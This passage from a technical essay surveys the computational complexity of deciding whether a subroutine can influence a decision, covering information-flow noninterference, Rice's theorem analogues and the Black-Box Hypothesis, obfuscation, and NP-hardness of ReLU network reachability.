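Splitting S into small modules and vetting each one separately may not save work, because ten modules with 1,000 states each can have 10³⁰ combined states. A good method could take time that grows quickly with the number of modules, but only polynomially with their size. Pressler reports a 2005 result by Stéphane Demri, François Laroussinie and Philippe Schnoebelen that such a method probably does not exist for systems of interacting finite-state machines. His conclusion that correctness does not decompose seems too strong as a rule for engineers, because the result covers arbitrary combinations of modules and designers can choose modules that interact in simple ways.

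He also points out that some imprecise checks take little computation, including one for whether a particular variable may affect a program's result. The simplest version tracks which variables feed into which others and ignores what the formulas compute. If nothing connects a variable to the result, the variable cannot affect it. Otherwise the check returns "may affect", which is often a false alarm. In Pressler's program, the function that receives e tries both values of f, and setting f to true makes "e or f" true whatever e is. So e never changes that function's answer, but the simple check would still flag e because it appears in the formula.

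### Counting the inputs that matter

Designers might want to know how many inputs give S influence. In the three-bit example, the original circuit has one such input. If we remove the condition that a and c are not both 1, there are three.

Counting the inputs that make a circuit output 1 is complete for #P, the class of problems whose answer is the number of certificates for an instance of an NP problem. Finding the exact count is at least as hard as deciding influence, because the count is zero exactly when S has non-influence. It is probably much harder, because Toda's theorem implies that a fast method for exact counting would give a fast method for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which begins with NP and coNP. NP problems have the form "is there a y such that...?", and each higher level of the hierarchy allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every".

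### Finding which answers fixed a decision

A problem at the second level of this hierarchy comes up when a decision program calls several subroutines. After a decision, the designers may want to find the smallest set of answers that guaranteed it, whatever the other subroutines returned. Suppose the program acts if at least two of three subroutines return 1, and their answers are 1, 1 and 0. The two 1s guarantee the decision, but no single answer does. For that decision, the designers only need to trust the two subroutines that returned 1.

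Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models call such a set a sufficient reason, though theirs contains features of the model's input rather than subroutines' answers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that determining whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists is complete for the second level when the model is a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves the same for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In both cases, one can guess a set of k features, but confirming that no change to the other features alters the output is itself a coNP problem.

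The problem is still hard when the set doesn't have to be as small as possible. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) explains that finding any sufficient reason with no unnecessary features is NP-hard in general. If the output never changes, the only such reason is the empty set, so finding one also shows whether any feature matters. For a single decision tree, however, a computer can find one quickly.

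Allowing some exceptions seems to make the problem harder. The set of features then only has to preserve the output for at least a fraction δ of the possible values of the other features. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) reports that finding the smallest such set for a circuit is complete for NP^PP whenever 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. Even checking a proposed set involves counting the values of the other features that preserve the output.

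### Noninterference and information leaks

Computer security has matching results for noninterference. They concern Boolean programs, whose variables can only be true or false, with secret inputs and a public output.

Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010) proved in *Quantitative Information Flow* that this problem is coNP-complete for programs without loops. One can check the property by encoding two runs of the program on different secrets as a single logical formula, which is true for some values exactly when the outputs can differ.

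A simple program shows why the problem is hard. Given any formula φ whose variables are secret, the program outputs "φ and h", where h is one more secret bit. If φ is never true, the output is always false and reveals nothing, but if φ is true for some values, flipping h changes the output for those values. Proving noninterference for this program is therefore the same as proving that φ is never true.

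Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) showed in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* that checking noninterference becomes PSPACE-complete when programs can contain loops. Chadha and Ummels (2012) showed in *The Complexity of Quantitative Information Flow in Recursive Programs* that it is PSPACE-hard even for programs with only one secret bit and one output bit. Such a program has only two runs to compare, but each may take exponentially long.

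Chadha and Ummels also proved that noninterference is EXPTIME-complete for programs with recursion. The stack of unfinished calls in such a program can grow without a fixed limit, but the question is still decidable because the program can access only the most recent call. Some of these programs run for a doubly exponential number of steps, yet their method finds the output in exponential time. This is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, which rules out a shortcut that works for every program but allows one for a restricted class.

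Similar results hold for running time, which the definition of influence leaves out. Determining whether a secret can change the number of steps is PSPACE-complete for programs with loops and EXPTIME-complete for recursive programs. Including running time would make a proof cover more without moving the problem into a higher complexity class in either case.

A designer may prefer to measure how much a program reveals, which is called quantitative information flow. Suppose a secret consists of two random bits. A program that copies the secret to its output leaks 2 bits. A login program that reveals only whether the secret matches a fixed guess leaks about 0.81 bits, measured as the average reduction in uncertainty (Shannon entropy). Noninterference corresponds to a leak of exactly zero.

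Measuring a leak appears to be harder than ruling one out. Yasuoka and Terauchi showed that even determining which of two programs leaks more is #P-hard for programs without loops. They can count the assignments that make a formula true by comparing a program built from the formula with programs whose leaks are known, which takes at most 197 comparisons for 64 variables. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) proves that determining whether a leak stays below a given limit is hard for PP, a class that includes deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) finds that computing how much an observer learns from one particular output is also #P-hard.

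| Boolean program | Noninterference | Is the leak at most q bits? (Shannon entropy) | How much does one output reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | coNP-complete | PP-hard | #P-hard |
| With loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| With recursion | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The results for recursive programs are the only ones in the table that rule out a polynomial-time method without any unproved assumption.

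Another measure, based on min-entropy, is easier to bound. For programs whose only inputs are uniformly random secrets, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Three secrets that produce three different outputs are therefore enough to prove that such a program leaks more than 1 bit. Yasuoka and Terauchi used this to show that checking any fixed limit is coNP-complete for programs without loops, the same as noninterference. For a single yes-or-no decision, though, the measure shows only whether the secret ever matters. The leak is 1 bit if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so a secret that matters on half of all inputs gets the same score as one that matters on a single input.

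### Testing random inputs

Suppose S has 64 input bits and a computer can test a billion inputs per second. Checking all 2⁶⁴ inputs would take about 585 years.

Random testing takes much less time and gives a rough estimate of the fraction of inputs on which S has influence. About 38,000 random inputs are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, and the computer can test them in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. By Hoeffding's inequality, the required number is ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,000. This does not depend on the number of input bits, so 38,000 samples would also be enough for a circuit with 6,400 input bits.

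This is compatible with the hardness of counting, because an error of 0.01 is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ of the 2⁶⁴ inputs. An estimate of zero therefore does not distinguish a harmless subroutine from one with trillions of triggering inputs.

More testing helps slowly. If S influences the decision on one input in a thousand, about 6,900 random tests will find such an input with 99.9% probability. If S influences the decision on exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ inputs, 10¹² tests have only about a 5 in 100 million chance of finding it. If all 10¹² tests find no influence, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that S influences the decision on fewer than about 7 in a trillion inputs, which could still be as many as about 127 million inputs.

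Whether such rare inputs matter depends on where inputs come from in use. If inputs are random, as in the tests, a one-in-2⁶⁴ trigger will almost certainly never occur, but if another person or program can choose them, a single trigger is enough for the computation to influence the decision.

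## Is there a version of Rice's theorem for bounded programs?

Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial semantic property of programs, whereas each hardness result in the previous section concerns a single problem. The obvious analogue for circuits would replace "undecidable" with "NP-hard" and state that every non-trivial semantic property of circuits is NP-hard.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample to this version, the property of returning 0 when every input bit is 0. The property is semantic and non-trivial, but evaluating the circuit once is enough to check it, so it is NP-hard only if P equals NP. For arbitrary programs, the same property is undecidable.

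The proof of Rice's theorem does not carry over to small circuits. In that proof, the program T simulates a machine M for as long as M runs. To encode a hard question in the same way, a circuit would have to search through exponentially many possibilities before answering, and as far as anyone knows, a small circuit can't do that.

Researchers have repaired the statement either by considering fewer properties or by setting aside properties that a few test runs can settle.

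### Counting properties

*Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory* (Borchert and Stephan, 1996) limits the claim to counting properties. A counting property depends only on how many inputs make the circuit return 1. Each set A of natural numbers defines a counting property, which a circuit has if its count is in A. In the running example, non-influence is the counting property with A = {0}. "Returns 1 on an odd number of inputs" is another. The counterexample above is not a counting property, because two circuits can each return 1 on exactly one input and still differ on the all-zero input.

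Borchert and Stephan proved that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard. UP contains the NP problems in which every yes answer has exactly one certificate. One example is deciding whether a number N has a prime factor smaller than k. The certificate is the complete list of N's prime factors in increasing order, and each number has only one such list. UP lies between P and NP, and most researchers expect some of its problems to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

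The core of the proof is short:

1. If A is neither empty nor the set of all natural numbers, there is a number m such that exactly one of m and m + 1 is in A.
2. Take any instance of a problem in UP and convert its certificate checker into a circuit. This circuit returns 1 on exactly one input if the answer is yes, and on none if the answer is no.
3. Add a part that returns 1 on exactly m further inputs. The total is now m + 1 if the answer is yes and m if it is no.
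4. An algorithm that determines whether the total is in A therefore solves the original problem.

Hemaspaandra and Rothe explain in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* that the problem is coNP-hard if A is finite and nonempty, and NP-hard if A leaves out at least one value but only finitely many. These cases include non-influence and influence, which the previous section already classified. The theorem adds more when A is a set such as the odd numbers, where infinitely many values are in A and infinitely many are not.

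Hemaspaandra and Rothe also strengthened the result by replacing "exactly one certificate" with "at most k certificates", for any constant k. For many choices of A, they proved a still stronger bound, hardness for the class SPP. In an SPP problem, the number of certificates is some known number N if the answer is no and N + 1 if it is yes. Their proof requires a fast way to produce arbitrarily large members and non-members of A. The reduction starts with a large non-member and a larger member, and repeatedly halves the interval between them until it finds neighbors u and u + 1, of which only u + 1 is in A. It then adds u − N inputs that make the circuit return 1, so the total is u if the answer is no and u + 1 if it is yes.

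This proof doesn't work if A is finite, and Hemaspaandra and Rothe explain why another is unlikely to succeed. When A is finite, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem if it can get instant answers to NP questions. If the problem were SPP-hard, algorithms of this kind could solve every problem in SPP, which few researchers believe.

UP-hardness is formally weaker than NP-hardness, but randomness removes most of the difference. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a fast procedure that adds random conditions to a formula. If the formula has satisfying assignments, there is a reasonable chance that exactly one remains. If it has none, the new formula has none either. Hemaspaandra and Rothe report that Borchert and Stephan used this to show that every non-trivial counting property is hard for NP or coNP under randomized translations. A fast algorithm for any of these properties,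 even for whether the number of satisfying assignments is odd, would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for satisfiability.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Barak and colleagues kept all the semantic properties but counted a property as trivial if a fast algorithm can decide it with only black-box access to the circuit. For example, a single run shows what a circuit returns on the all-zero input, without anyone reading its code. They conjectured that every semantic property a fast algorithm can decide by reading the circuit is trivial in this sense.

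"Fast" here means randomized polynomial time with an error probability below 1/3 on every circuit. The problems that such algorithms solve form the class **BPP**. Barak and colleagues first published the conjecture in 2001 as a "scaled-down" Rice's theorem, and later papers call it the Black-Box Hypothesis.

The black-box algorithm also receives the size of the circuit, so that both algorithms have a comparable amount of time. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, point out that this limits where a counterexample could be found. If the smallest circuit for a function of n bits has close to 2ⁿ gates, the black-box algorithm has time to query every input, build its own circuit from the answers, and run the code-reading algorithm on that circuit. Reading the code can therefore save a lot of time only if the circuit is far smaller than a table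 of its outputs. In practice, this is true of any subroutine with 64 or more input bits, since nobody can build a circuit with 2⁶⁴ gates.

### How many queries a black box needs

In the running example, influence is a semantic property that an algorithm cannot decide quickly with only black-box access to S. A deterministic algorithm may have to query all 2ⁿ inputs, because S might return 1 only on the last one it queries.

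Random choices help very little. Consider an algorithm that makes at most q queries:

1. If S always returns 0, the algorithm must report non-influence with probability at least 2/3.
2. Now change S so that it returns 1 on a single input, chosen at random. The algorithm gets the same answers as before unless it happens to query that input, which has a probability of at most q/2ⁿ.
3. It therefore still reports non-influence with probability at least 2/3 − q/2ⁿ. This is now the wrong answer, so the probability can be at most 1/3.
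4. It follows that q is at least 2ⁿ/3.

For 64 input bits, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ queries. Knowing the size of S does not help, because a circuit that recognizes a single input needs fewer than 2n gates, and a circuit that always returns 0 can be padded with unused gates to the same size. Impagliazzo and colleagues note that even a quantum algorithm needs on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² queries, about 4 billion for 64 bits.

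According to *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious*, if a verifier can only query a function, even a prover who knows the code cannot convince it in an exchange of polynomial length that the function is always 0. A vendor therefore cannot prove to customers that a module is harmless if they can run it but not read its code.

Some properties of a circuit with n input bits compare as follows:

| Property | Black-box queries | Difficulty when reading the code |
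|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 on the all-zero input | 1 | Polynomial time |
| Returns the same answer on the all-zero and all-one inputs | 2 | Polynomial time |
| Returns 1 on at least one input | About 2ⁿ | NP-complete |
| Returns 1 on an odd number of inputs | About 2ⁿ | UP-hard, and NP-hard under randomized translations |

The table is consistent with the hypothesis, but only because nobody has found a fast algorithm for the last two rows. If every problem in NP were in BPP, a fast randomized algorithm could decide from the code whether a circuit ever returns 1. The hypothesis would then imply that a fast black-box algorithm exists for the same property, which the query bound rules out. So a proof of the hypothesis would also prove that NP is not contained in BPP, and therefore that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem.

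According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), most researchers believe the exponential time hypothesis, under which satisfiability takes at least 2^(αn) steps for some α greater than 0. This is weaker than the strong exponential time hypothesis, and under it, having the code could still help a great deal. If α were 0.1, the lower bound for 100 input bits would be only about 1,000 steps, compared with about 4 × 10²⁹ black-box queries.

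### Program obfuscation

The conjecture came out of research on program obfuscation, the rewriting of a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand its code. Barak and colleagues studied an ideal version called the virtual black box, in which anything a fast algorithm can work out from the obfuscated code can also be worked out by another fast algorithm with only black-box access to the program.

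If every circuit could be obfuscated into a virtual black box, the Black-Box Hypothesis would be true. Suppose an algorithm R decides some semantic property by reading a circuit's code. Obfuscation leaves the circuit's function unchanged, so R must give the same answer on the obfuscated version. Whatever R can compute from that version, some fast algorithm can compute with only black-box access to the original, so that algorithm can decide the property too.

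Barak and colleagues proved that no general method of producing virtual black boxes exists. The idea is easiest to see with two programs that share a secret input a and a secret nonzero value b:

- C returns b when its input is a, and returns 0 otherwise.
- D takes the text of another program, runs it on a for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is b.

Anyone who has the text of C can give it to D and get the answer 1. If C is replaced by a program that always returns 0, D returns 0. Obfuscating C doesn't hide this difference, because the obfuscated text is still a program that returns b on input a. But someone with only black-box access to both programs can't tell the two cases apart without guessing the secrets.

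Circuits need a more complicated construction because a circuit can only read inputs of a fixed length. Barak and colleagues solved this with encryption, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. They did not need this assumption to rule out obfuscators that run in polynomial time. Such an obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function, and the existence of one-way functions implies that the obfuscator cannot exist.

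This removes one route to proving the Black-Box Hypothesis and refutes a stronger version of it, in which the algorithms only have to be correct on circuits from some specified family. Barak and colleagues constructed a family in which a fast algorithm can recover a secret bit from the code of any member, while black-box access reveals essentially nothing about that bit. Their construction does not refute the original hypothesis, which concerns algorithms that are correct on every circuit. A counterexample based on the secret bit would also need a fast way to recognize which circuits belong to the family, and none is known.

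A weaker form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, seems possible. It requires only that, if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no fast algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Chapman and Williams report that it exists under plausible but unproved assumptions. Impagliazzo and colleagues asked whether it could help prove or disprove the Black-Box Hypothesis. It does not directly do either, because its guarantee covers only circuits that compute the same function, and a semantic property has the same value for all such circuits.

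Obfuscation makes code intractable to analyze rather than undecidable. *Deobfuscation is in NP* (Appel, 2002) argues that, under very general assumptions about how an obfuscator works, undoing it is no harder than solving NP problems. One can guess the original program and the obfuscator's random choices, then check the guess by rerunning the obfuscator. If P equaled NP, this kind of obfuscation would offer no protection.

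### What a counterexample would imply

Disproving the hypothesis may be difficult too. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that it is false if and only if circuit satisfiability has a fairly efficient algorithm. One direction follows from the query bound, at least when "fairly efficient" means randomized polynomial time. They used a measure called sensitivity to prove part of the other direction.

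A circuit with n input bits computes a function that can be written as a table with 2ⁿ entries, one for each input. The sensitivity of a property at that table is the number of entries for which flipping that entry alone changes whether the function has the property. "Returns 1 on at least one input" has the highest possible sensitivity at the all-zero table, because flipping any entry makes the property true. High sensitivity makes black-box testing slow, since an algorithm has to check most of the sensitive entries to be sure that none has been flipped.

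Suppose an algorithm R can quickly decide some property from the code, and the property is highly sensitive at a function f that has a small circuit F. Impagliazzo and colleagues use R to test whether another circuit C ever returns 1:

1. Apply Valiant and Vazirani's procedure to C, so that if C returns 1 on any inputs, there is a good chance that exactly one of them remains.
2. Shift the inputs by a random amount, which moves the remaining one to a random place in the table.
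3. Combine the result with F, so that the new circuit returns the opposite of F's answer wherever the shifted version of C returns 1, and F's answer everywhere else.
4. Run R on F and on the new circuit, and compare the verdicts.

If C never returns 1, the new circuit computes f and R's output cannot change. If C returns 1 on some input, the new circuit may differ from f in exactly one random entry, in which case R's output changes if that entry is sensitive. When only a small fraction of the entries are sensitive, one attempt will usually miss them, so Impagliazzo and colleagues add a method for increasing the chance of success.

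They conclude that a counterexample would give circuits of less than exponential size for satisfiability if its sensitivity is exponential in n at a function whose circuit is much smaller than exponential. The result is non-uniform, which means that a suitable circuit exists for each input length but there may be no fast way to find it. The conclusion is stronger for counting properties. Every non-trivial counting property is sensitive to at least half of the table at some function with a small circuit, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give polynomial-size circuits for satisfiability.

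A general proof would need to cover counterexamples that are not known to have a suitable function f. In 2017, nobody had ruled out that some properties needed many queries without being very sensitive at any function. Hao Huang ruled this out in 2019 by proving the Sensitivity Conjecture, which says that query complexity and sensitivity are polynomially related. His theorem guarantees a function at which the property is sensitive, but that function might only have enormous circuits, and the argument above needs a function with a small circuit.

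### Algorithms too weak to run the code

Chapman and Williams proved versions of the hypothesis for algorithms much weaker than polynomial-time algorithms. They call the algorithm that examines the code an analyst. In one of their results, the analyst is itself a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with the same number of layers for every input length. A gate may have any number of inputs. Researchers proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity, meaning whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, unless they are exponentially large.

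The proof uses what Chapman and Williams call input switching. Suppose a polynomial-size analyst of this kind could decide influence in the running example, and let y be any bit string.

1. Write a circuit S that contains y as a constant, computes the parity of y, and returns the result whatever its own input is.
2. If y has an odd number of 1s, S always returns 1 and has influence. Otherwise, S always returns 0 and has non-influence.
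3. The descriptions of S for different strings y are identical except where the bits of y appear, so it takes almost no computation to write them.
4. Giving the description of S to the analyst therefore reveals the parity of y. But the analyst is a circuit of a kind that cannot compute parity, which is a contradiction.

The same argument works for any semantic property that some circuit C has and the always-zero circuit lacks. S now returns C's answer if the parity of y is odd and 0 if it is even. If the always-zero circuit has the property, the argument applies to the property's negation. These analysts therefore cannot decide any semantic property that distinguishes between circuits with the same number of inputs. They cannot even decide the counterexample from the start of this section, the answer on the all-zero input, because they are too weak to evaluate the circuits they are given.

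Chapman and Williams showed that a circuit with d layers is a black box in this sense to an analyst with just one layer fewer, even if the analyst is far larger than polynomial size. But the method fails for polynomial-time analysts. They can evaluate S, so they can easily learn the parity of y from the description of S, and the proof reaches no contradiction.

Chapman and Williams also showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a standard conjecture for nondeterministic circuits. A nondeterministic circuit has extra input bits for a guess, and it accepts an input if at least one guess makes it output 1. Evaluating such a circuit on a single input is therefore a satisfiability problem. They proved that these circuits behave like black boxes to polynomial-size analysts if and only if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits. In 2021 they described the original hypothesis, for ordinary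 circuits, as a major open problem, and it still appears to be open.

### Non-influence as a semantic property

Because non-influence is a semantic property of S, Rice's theorem applies to it whenever it is non-trivial. For circuits, the difficulty of deciding non-influence also depends on how the decision program D uses S's answer. If D ignores S on all but 1,000 known inputs, non-influence can still be non-trivial, but running S on those inputs is enough to decide it without reading its code. If D acts on a veto from S on any of the 2ⁿ inputs, as in the running example, deciding non-influence is coNP-complete.

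Every other case where D is also a circuit can be turned into a counting problem. D and S combine into a circuit E that returns 1 if its input is admissible and D acts differently with S's answer than with the default. S has non-influence exactly when E never returns 1. This doesn't make every case hard, because E may have a simple structure that a general circuit lacks.

Designers are unlikely to find another counting property of E to vet that is easier to decide. The results on counting properties show that a fast algorithm for any non-trivial one would also give a surprisingly fast algorithm for satisfiability.

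Restricting the form of the code is more promising. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is false for read-once branching programs, flowcharts that test one input bit at each step and never test the same bit twice on any path. If such a flowchart has a path from the start to the answer 1, some input follows that path, because the tests along it cannot contradict each other. A computer can therefore decide whether the flowchart ever returns 1 by searching for such a path, which takes time proportional to the flowchart's size. A laptop with the code can check a flowchart with a million steps in about a second, while black-box access still requires about 6 × 10¹⁸ queries for a flowchart with a 64-bit input.

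## How hard is the question for a neural network?

A whitelist will often have to cover learned networks, which designers cannot vet by reading the code. Suppose S returns 1 when a network's output N(x) is at least some threshold τ. Deciding whether S has influence then means deciding whether any admissible input x makes N(x) ≥ τ, which is a reachability problem. Here, the admissible inputs are lists of numbers that satisfy certain linear inequalities, such as each number being between 0 and 1.

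Many other decision programs lead to the same kind of problem. Suppose N gives a score to each of five actions, the decision program takes the action with the highest score, and the default is action 3, which also wins any tie. S has influence if one of the other four actions can get a higher score than action 3. Checking this means solving four reachability problems, each about the difference between two outputs.

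Verification researchers usually ask the opposite question, whether the output stays within a safe set for every allowed input. This is why *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) lists verification as coNP-hard, while papers on reachability describe it as NP-hard. As with circuits, deciding whether there is influence corresponds to the NP problem, and deciding whether there is none corresponds to the coNP problem.

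### Guessing which units are active

A ReLU unit adds a constant called a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, then applies the ReLU function to the total. The unit is active if the total is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing which units are active makes the whole network linear.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, used this to prove that reachability is in NP. Their certificate is a list that marks each unit as active or inactive. A checker then works as follows:

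1. For each unit marked active, require its total to be at least 0 and its output to equal that total.
2. For each unit marked inactive, require its total to be at most 0 and its output to equal 0.
3. Add the inequalities that define the admissible inputs, together with N(x) ≥ τ.
4. Use linear programming to determine whether any values meet all these requirements. This takes polynomial time.

For example, let N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with both inputs between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 1, the list "active, inactive" is a certificate because its requirements reduce to x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, which the input (1, 0) meets. If the threshold is 1.5, S has non-influence, but proving it this way requires ruling out all four lists. Two of them force x₁ and x₂ to be equal, which makes the output 0, and the other two allow outputs of at most 1.

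The input itself is perhaps a more natural certificate, and Guy Katz and colleagues used it in 2017 when they claimed that the problem is NP-complete. But a certificate has to be short, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out this gap and closed it with a standard result about linear programs. If a linear program has rational coefficients and an optimal solution, then it has an optimal solution that we can write down in polynomial length. So if a network can reach the threshold, it does so on some input with a short description.

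The ReLU units make the problem hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that without them the network is linear, and reachability can be decided with a single linear program.

### Turning a formula into a network

The proof that reachability is NP-hard starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

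To translate a formula into a network, Sälzer and Lange use small components called gadgets. With 1 for true and 0 for false, they are:

- For negation, 1 − x.
- For a clause whose three parts have the values u, v and w, 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v − w). This returns 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- For combining m clauses, the sum of their outputs, which equals m only if every clause is true.
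- For forcing an input to be 0 or 1, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½. This equals 0 only if x is 0 or 1.

The last gadget is necessary because the network accepts any real number. For example, a formula can contain the same three variables in eight clauses, one for each combination of negations. Every assignment makes one clause false, so the formula is contradictory. But if all three inputs are ½, each clause gadget receives a total of 1.5 and returns 1, as if all eight clauses were true.

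Katz and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a different gadget, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small constant. They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But the output is 0 for every x from ε to 1 − ε, so an input of ½ passes the test. Both teams later repaired the gadget in different ways.

Sälzer and Lange then showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough. (A hidden layer is a layer of units between the inputs and the output.) For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their construction is:

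1. Create one input between 0 and 1 for each variable.
2. For each input x, add ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) to the output. This is ½ if x is 0 or 1, and less otherwise.
3. For each clause, subtract ReLU(1 − u − v − w) from the output. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one.
4. Set the threshold to n/2.

The output never exceeds n/2. It equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so S has influence exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

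Consider a formula with four variables and these clauses:

- a or b or c
- not a or b or not c
- not b or c or d

The network has 11 ReLU units, two for each variable and one for each clause, and its threshold is 2. If b and d are 1 and the other inputs are 0, all three clauses are true and the output is 2. If every input is 0, the first clause is false and the output is 1. If every input is ½, no clause subtracts anything, but the terms for the variables are all 0, so the output is 0.

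A computer can write down this network almost as quickly as it can read the formula, so influence is NP-hard.

### Which restrictions help?

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is 0, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number, such as −1, 0 and 1. The networks in this proof have eight layers and two inputs for each variable.

Restricting the signs of the weights can make the question easier, depending on which outputs count as a veto. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. Linear programming can find the lowest output of such a network in polynomial time, but finding the highest output is NP-hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves the hardness result with a network that receives a number between 0 and 1 for each node of a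 graph and adds up the differences |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of linked nodes. Its highest output is the largest number of links that we can cut by dividing the nodes into two groups. Finding this number is MAX-CUT, a standard NP-hard problem.

Vetting an input-convex subroutine is therefore easy if it returns 1 when the network's output is low, but coNP-hard in general if it returns 1 when the output is high.

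### The cost for one network

NP-hardness describes how the computation required grows over an unlimited family of networks. For one trained network, an exact answer takes a fixed amount of computation. A network with 1,000 ReLU units can be checked by solving at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ linear programs, or about 10³⁰¹. That is far too many to run, but it is an upper limit, and NP-hardness does not imply that any particular network comes close to it. A designer vetting one network only needs a method that works on that network.

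The network's shape gives a better estimate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for networks with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each. It runs in time n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network.

The algorithm is easiest to picture with two inputs and one hidden layer. Each unit switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. With a thousand units, the lines divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions, so most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units never occur. The network is linear within each region, so the algorithm lists the regions and solves a linear program for each one. Each further layer can divide the regions again, and with more inputs the first layer can create many more regions.

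If d and h are both fixed, the running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows quickly with d and h. For 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units, n^(hd) is 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰.

A better algorithm might keep the exponent constant and let d affect only a multiplying factor, as in 2ᵈ × n³. Problems that have such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Whether reachability is fixed-parameter tractable was an open problem in 2025. Froese and colleagues showed that it almost certainly is not, even for networks with one hidden layer.

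The proof by Froese and colleagues starts from a graph whose nodes have k different colors. The problem is whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each color, all linked to one another. They build a network with only k inputs, however large the graph is, because a single real number can identify one node among thousands. If the k nodes exist, the network's highest output is k + k(k − 1)/2, one point for each node and one for each link between them. Otherwise, it is at least one point lower. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the running time of every algorithm for the graph problem has an exponent that grows in proportion to k. Since the network has k inputs, the exponent for networks must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d.

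Having few inputs is not enough if the network can be arbitrarily deep. Froese and colleagues proved that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single input when nothing limits the number of layers. A deep network can fold its input again and again. For example, two ReLU units can compute

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T thirty times takes only 60 units and produces a zigzag with 2³⁰ linear pieces, about a billion.

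An efficient guarantee for every network of a given shape therefore requires both few inputs and few layers. A small controller that reads a few sensors might meet both conditions, but a network that reads images or text does not.

### Margins of error and random noise

Accepting a small margin of error made an open problem decidable for sigmoid networks, but the problem remains NP-hard for ReLU networks even with a fairly large margin.

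Soltanalian built another network from a 3-SAT formula. When all inputs are 0 or 1, each true clause adds ⅓ to the output and each false clause adds nothing. Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot raise the maximum, because rounding each of them to 0 or 1 cannot lower the output. The highest output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

Johan Håstad's work on approximation implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish a network whose output reaches m/3 from one whose output never exceeds 90% of m/3. If the threshold is m/3, even designers who are willing to reject any network that comes within 10% of it have no fast method that clears all the other harmless networks, unless P equals NP.

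If hard networks are rare and depend on precisely chosen weights, a noisy process like training might never produce them. Soltanalian tested this idea mathematically by adding random noise to every weight and bias in the network above. The original values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

The gap between the two kinds of network and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, but the effect of the noise is smaller. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is therefore at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian concludes that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no method that always answers correctly can run in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of every network.

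The result rules out a guarantee that covers all networks, including those that someone designed to be hard before adding the noise. Soltanalian does not claim that ordinary trained networks are usually hard.

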